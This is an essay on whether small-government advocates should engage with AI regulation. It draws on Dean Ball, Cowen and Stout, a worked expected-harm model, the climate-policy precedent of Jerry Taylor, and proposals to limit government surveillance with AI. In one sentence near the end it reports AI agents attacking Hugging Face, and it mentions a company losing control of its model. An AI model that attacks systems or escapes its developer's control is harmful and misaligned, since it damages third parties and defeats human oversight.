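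In *Before Leviathan Wakes*, Dean Ball argues that engaging with regulation would serve small-government aims better than denial. He writes that most libertarians who fear a state takeover of AI have denied that catastrophic risks exist, and have played them down in "increasingly rococo ways" as the risks became clearer. He calls this a bad strategy that at best gains them a little time. Because he expects the state to step in anyway, he wants its critics to "own the issue" and set narrow limits on its role.

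Tyler Cowen reaches the same conclusion in Marginal Revolution's *A simple model of AI governance* (2026). He trusts companies with powerful AI more than he trusts the government, whoever is in power. But he thinks a federal government that feels it has no control will "lunge and take over the whole thing", so he proposed the principle of limited interference that Ball adopted. There is reason to doubt that limited control would satisfy officials, since Anthropic was already supplying models for classified work when the Defense Department turned against it.

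Demands for regulation are also growing without libertarian support. *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process* (MacCarthy and Beier, 2026) responds to the summer's cyberattacks by asking policymakers to oversee the writing of scientific protocols for AI experiments. This would reach much further into a company than California's reporting rules do. A libertarian who took the attacks seriously can propose a narrower rule, such as a duty to keep test machines off the internet, while one who dismissed them can only oppose the plan.

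One reader of Hyperdimensional, Ball's newsletter, doubted that governments would do much about AI until a disaster forced them to. If so, the draft laws already written when it happens will matter a great deal. Congress passed the Patriot Act within 45 days of the September 2001 attacks. Milton Friedman thought that what governments do in a crisis depends on the ideas "lying around", and he saw it as his job to keep free-market ideas available. Ball does not cite Friedman, but the same reasoning suggests having a limited AI law ready.

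Small-government advocates also have expertise that the drafters of an AI law will need, although Ball does not develop this point. They have spent decades studying how agencies expand and how companies capture them. Someone who knows Yandle's work would notice a clause that gave existing companies an automatic licence. But a legislator trying to prevent a catastrophe is unlikely to take drafting advice from someone who denies the risk.

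### The case against

People who accept that the danger is real could end up with broader laws than they want. In *AI Risk and the Very Large Hammer*, published on the free-market blog Truth on the Market, Kristian Stout (2026) grants that AI is risky but criticises Ball's remedy. He points out that private auditors would need licences, access to companies' systems, and the power to demand information and withdraw certificates. He concludes that the plan "does not replace state oversight so much as reorganize it". He also warns that if people treat AI as a single thing, any risk from it can justify supervising all of it. Ball has a similar worry. He told 80,000 Hours in December 2025 that his big concern was locking in a poor arrangement.

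A libertarian's support could also make a self-serving proposal look respectable. Another reader of Hyperdimensional accused Ball of helping Anthropic and its peers, which the reader believes want regulation before customers realise that freely downloadable models are good enough and much cheaper. In Yandle's terms, the companies would be the bootleggers and the libertarian their Baptist. The reader asked for rules that do not amount to a ban on open models, a sensible condition for anyone's support.

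Engagement can split the coalition too, as the attacks on Ball showed, but the American right was already dividing over AI. The American Enterprise Institute has set up a council on AI ethics made up mostly of social conservatives, and Compact describes growing tension between religious conservatives and accelerationists. One of its editors called this division "the most momentous determinant of the future of the American right wing". Denial might keep the accelerationists loyal but drive religious conservatives away.

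The simplest objection to engagement concerns honesty. It is honest for people who think the danger is unreal to say so, and a think tank that feigned alarm to gain influence would deserve less trust on everything else. But engagement does not require pretending. A sceptic can put the risk at 0.1% and still explain what a tolerable law would look like, just as a lawyer can argue that a client never signed a contract and that the contract would be void even if he had. The sceptic's case for such a law will, however, persuade fewer people after they have heard the low estimate.

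An organisation can publish different views on regulation without any writer having to adopt another's opinion. In September, Cato published Schlott, who was suspicious of the rush to regulate, and in November it published Londoño, who argued that the new Congress could pass a sensible, light law.

### When engagement pays

A simple calculation captures the disagreement between Ball and his critics, though neither side puts it this way. Let q be the chance that Congress passes a major AI law, and h the harm it would do to liberty. The expected harm is q × h. Engagement probably raises q because it removes some of the opposition, and it lowers h if the people who engage can get the worst clauses taken out. Engagement serves small-government aims only if it lowers q × h overall.

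| Assumption | Expected harm with denial | Expected harm with engagement | Better strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement halves the harm | 0.6 × 100 = 60 | 0.8 × 50 = 40 | Engagement |
| Engagement cuts the harm by a fifth | 0.6 × 100 = 60 | 0.8 × 80 = 64 | Denial |
| A law is unlikely without engagement | 0.2 × 100 = 20 | 0.5 × 50 = 25 | Denial |
| A law is almost certain | 0.95 × 100 = 95 | 1 × 80 = 80 | Engagement |

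The numbers are invented, but they show why the case for engagement depends so much on how likely a law is to pass without it. When a law is almost certain, engagement can hardly make it more likely, so even a small improvement to the law is worth having. When a law is unlikely, engagement may help to pass one that would otherwise have failed. Ball's argument is strong because he thinks state intervention is inevitable, but someone who expects Congress to remain deadlocked has less reason to accept it.

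In late 2026 the evidence on this point is mixed, since most Americans want safety standards but Congress has passed nothing. In the example's terms, the presidential veto that Londoño relies on keeps h low for any law that passes before Trump leaves office in January 2029. Libertarians who expect a less friendly president after him therefore have a reason to settle now, unless they think a later Congress would expand a light law into a heavy one.

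So far the example counts only the harm that laws do. If AI might cause a catastrophe, a small-government advocate should count that too, because the people it killed would also lose their liberty. In the second row of the table, engagement loses by 64 to 60. If a catastrophe would be twenty times as bad as the worst law, or 2,000 on the same scale, engagement is the better choice as long as it reduces the chance of catastrophe by more than 0.2 percentage points, because 0.2% of 2,000 is 4. That reduction is about a fifteenth of the risk by the AI specialists' estimate of 3%, but more than half of it by the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38%. If Hanson and Belrose are right that regulation could make AI more dangerous, the possibility of catastrophe counts against engagement instead.

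A smaller disaster could leave most people alive and very frightened. Suppose there is a 10% chance of one, and that Congress would certainly respond with a law with a harm of 300. With denial, the expected harm from laws rises from 60 to 84. With engagement, it rises from 64 to about 78 if a modest law already in force calms Congress enough to reduce the new law's harm to 200, or to about 88 if the earlier law has no such effect. The figure is higher still if the earlier law makes the new one more harmful by giving officials an agency to expand, as the ratchet effect suggests it might. The case for engaging early therefore depends partly on whether moderate laws make Congress's response to a disaster milder or harsher.

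### The climate precedent

Free-market groups faced a similar choice over climate change. Jerry Taylor worked at the Cato Institute for 23 years, according to the Niskanen Center's *Jerry Taylor*, and spent much of that time arguing against climate action. He thought that warming would probably be modest and that preventing it would cost more than it was worth.

Taylor told Skibell (2017), in *Ex-skeptic on the libertarian case for climate action*, that he lost his arguments one at a time. He found that much of the science he had been citing was weak and some of it deliberately misleading. He then relied on cost-benefit analysis, until the Harvard economist Martin Weitzman showed that a small chance of extreme warming could dominate the calculation. The law professor Jonathan Adler reminded him that libertarians do not normally let one person destroy another's property just because the first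 gains more than the second loses. Finally, Bob Litterman, who had run risk analysis at Goldman Sachs, persuaded him that any reasonable price for the risk would justify aggressive action.

In *What Changed My Mind About Climate Change?*, Taylor (2019) explains Litterman's point by comparing shares with bonds. Shares will probably earn more, but investors still buy bonds for protection if the economy collapses. He writes that an argument that rests on the most likely outcome is built on "analytic sand", because sensible people prepare for the whole range of outcomes. Miron's bet against extinction from AI is open to the same criticism.

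Taylor's change of mind was therefore sincere rather than tactical. He told Skibell that Cato had no space for anyone who wanted to argue for a carbon tax, so he left and co-founded the Niskanen Center in 2014. That September, Knappenberger (2014) announced in *Center for the Study of Science Expands* that Cato was expanding its own center of that name. Cato had at least raised the subject of a tax, however. republicEn's *Cato drops Pat Michaels climate shop* mentions a 2013 issue of Cato's magazine about how heavily to tax an unknown risk.

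The strategic argument came in Taylor (2015), in *The Conservative Case for a Carbon Tax*. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) was already regulating greenhouse gases, and Taylor saw "no plausible scenario" in which conservatives could stop it. He wanted them to trade a carbon tax for the regulations. He based his offer on a plan by Adele Morris, an economist at the Brookings Institution, which would:

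- tax carbon dioxide at $16 a ton, rising by 4% a year after inflation;
- cut the top corporate tax rate from 35% to 28%;
- suspend the EPA's greenhouse gas rules for eight years;
- repeal federal energy-efficiency standards, and subsidies and mandates for low-carbon energy.

Taylor would have gone further and permanently ended the agency's authority over greenhouse gases. One business group estimated that the agency's rules would cost more than $150 for each ton of carbon dioxide they prevented. The tax would also hedge against "panic-driven government responses" if warming turned out to be catastrophic. He quoted Hayek's complaint that conservatives reject new knowledge because they dislike what seems to follow from it. Hayek added that those conclusions often do not follow, but that people discover this only by helping to work out the consequences of the new knowledge.

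Taylor also told E&E News in 2015 that Republicans looked "alien" and "odd" to the public when they rejected atmospheric science.

### What each side achieved

Congress never passed a carbon tax, though the R Street Institute also supported one. By 2017 Taylor believed that 40 to 50 House Republicans and perhaps ten senators privately wanted to act on climate change. He compared them to prisoners whose guards, including the Competitive Enterprise Institute, would shoot anyone who ran for the fence alone, and he urged them to run together. But when the House passed a resolution condemning a carbon tax in July 2018, by 229 votes to 180, only six Republicans voted against it.

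In 2022 Democrats passed a climate law without any Republican votes. It offered hundreds of billions of dollars in clean-energy subsidies, the kind of policy that Taylor's bargain would have abolished. This supports Ball's claim that people who refuse to take part do not get to write the law. But Republicans repealed much of it three years later, so refusing hurt them less than he might expect.

Events so far have gone against Taylor's main prediction. On 18 February 2026 the EPA published its repeal of the 2009 finding that greenhouse gases endanger the public, along with its greenhouse gas limits for vehicles, and the Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program expects the rules for other industries to follow. Taylor said in 2015 that a future administration might try this, but doubted that a court would allow it. He may still be right about the courts. Jones Day's *Challenges to EPA's Repeal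 of the 2009 Endangerment Finding* (2026) describes two sets of lawsuits, one led by health and environmental groups and the other by state and local governments.

Cato closed its science centre in 2019 after its director, Pat Michaels, left. Waldman (2019), in *Cato closes its climate shop; Pat Michaels is out*, reports that Cato's officials had told Michaels they did not consider a think tank to be "in the science business". A spokeswoman denied that Cato had changed its position on climate change. Ryan Maue, who had worked with Michaels, said that Niskanen's moderate policy appealed to businesses that fund think tanks. But he credited Michaels with "lukewarming", the view that people are warming the planet by less than most scientists think. Many Republican legislators had in effect adopted that view by then.

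So far, people who played down climate change have got more of what they wanted from Washington than Taylor has. That counts against Ball's claim that denial gains only a little time, because on climate change it gained decades. It is a weaker test of Taylor's hedge, since no climate disaster has yet been sudden enough to cause the panic he feared.

The precedent also offers some evidence that engaging with regulation changes people's views. MasterResource, a free-market energy blog hostile to Taylor, complains that Niskanen drifted from libertarianism to what the think tank now calls moderation. Taylor's writing partly supports this. In 2015 he wanted a modest carbon tax in exchange for less regulation, and by 2019 he wanted to remove fossil fuels from the economy "as quickly as possible". But R Street backed a carbon tax and still disliked regulation, and one of its analysts later proposed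 the moratorium on state AI laws.

### Where AI differs from climate change

Small-government writers have themselves compared AI risk to climate change. James Broughel's *Rules for Robots*, from the Competitive Enterprise Institute, has a section on existential risk headed "Lessons from Kyoto". But some differences between the two problems make engagement more attractive for AI, and others make it less so.

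Denial of AI risk can be discredited faster than denial of climate risk, which favours engagement. Michaels could defend lukewarming for decades because the planet warms slowly, whereas one incident can refute a claim that AI agents are harmless. Governments also have a stronger motive to intervene in AI, because controlling it might give them a weapon, which regulating carbon dioxide does not. Cowen's fear of a sudden government takeover therefore has no real parallel in climate policy.

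The remedies proposed for AI risk weaken the case for engaging with regulation. A carbon tax leaves officials little discretion because a ton of carbon dioxide is measurable. AI risk has no such unit, so most AI rules rely on someone's judgement, which companies can influence. Several leading AI companies are also asking for regulation, which gives libertarians more reason to be suspicious of the proposed bills.

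The slippery-slope objection is probably stronger for AI too. Taylor dismissed it by citing the law professor Eugene Volokh, who thinks one concession is most likely to lead to others when people feel unable to judge an issue for themselves, do not already hold strong views about it, and are pragmatic rather than ideological. Taylor pointed out that conservative opponents of a carbon tax met none of these conditions. But many voters meet them quite well on AI, since few rank it among their most important issues.

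The evidence also differs. Taylor could cite a review in which 97% of the scientific papers that took a position attributed global warming to humans. Nothing comparable exists for AI catastrophe, so a sceptic can doubt the danger without rejecting established science. That makes denial more defensible for AI than it was for climate change, but it also means that engagement requires a smaller concession, since a libertarian need only accept that the danger might be real.

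Taylor offered a tax in exchange for ending federal regulation. In AI policy, a libertarian could similarly accept federal audits in exchange for overriding state laws. But the EPA's rules were expensive, while the state AI laws now in force cost developers very little. The AI bargain would therefore be worse for libertarians, who would concede more to remove a smaller burden.

### Three ways to engage

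Small-government advocates can help shape the rules for companies, propose remedies other than regulation, or try to limit the government's own use of AI. Each option has different drawbacks.

California shows how engaging with regulation can work. In September 2024 Governor Newsom vetoed a bill that would have required developers to be able to shut down their largest models. Ball had opposed the bill, but he told Lawfare afterwards that one of its ideas, making developers disclose their safety plans, was "just a good idea in general for the industry". A year later, Newsom signed SB 53, which kept the published plans and dropped the shutdown requirement. Many other people had argued for disclosure, so Ball may have made little difference. Opponents had also helped stop the first bill before anyone wrote the milder one, which suggests a libertarian movement can benefit from having both people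 who engage with regulation and people who refuse to.

The second approach is to accept that the danger is real and look for a remedy that does not involve a regulator. The Daily Economy's *The Paradox of Turnkey Totalitarianism* rejects even "reasonable regulation", pointing out that states have killed far more people than companies or individuals have. It attributes the belief that only the state can reduce existential threats to a failure of imagination. Stout offers more specific suggestions, such as having AI companies look for unusual patterns of use and check the identity of customers who want the most dangerous capabilities. Like Buterin, he would also spread defensive tools widely instead of relying on a few licensed auditors for safety.

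This approach does less to encourage legislation, because it offers legislators an alternative to a new agency. They might still accept the premise and ignore the remedy. Stout's suggestions also deal mainly with misuse. Checking a customer's identity would not have stopped OpenAI's agents from attacking Hugging Face, because no customer was involved.

The third approach doesn't require belief in superintelligence. In 2026 Ball discussed autonomous weapons and mass surveillance with Mounk, in *Dean Ball on Who Should Control AI*, and in an EconTalk interview on the site of the Hoover Institution (2026). According to Stout, Ball argued in the EconTalk interview that the legal definition of surveillance no longer matches what a government can do by using AI to analyse data that anyone can buy.

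Until recently, the cost of reading such data protected most people. Suppose an analyst needs an hour to study one person's purchased records. Covering 330 million Americans once a year would take 165,000 full-time analysts, who would cost $16.5 billion at $100,000 each. If AI could do the work for ten cents a person, the total would fall to $33 million. The government could then watch everybody without Congress passing a new surveillance law.

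Legislators already have some ideas to build on. In April 2024 the House passed a bill to stop agencies from buying personal data that they would otherwise need a warrant to obtain, though the Senate never voted on it. LawAI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* lists other questions in the debate, such as whether the military may use language models in lethal autonomous weapons, and what a contract that allows "any lawful use" permits. Londoño has also called for guardrails on the government.

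Limiting the government's use of AI is probably the safest place for small-government advocates to start. It draws on what they know about abuse of power and gives them allies on the left, as the joint brief by Cato and civil-liberties groups in the Anthropic case showed. It does not help incumbents keep out competitors, and it gives accelerationists little reason to object. It could also prevent some catastrophes, for example by keeping unreliable AI out of weapons, but it would do almost nothing about a private company that loses control of its own model.
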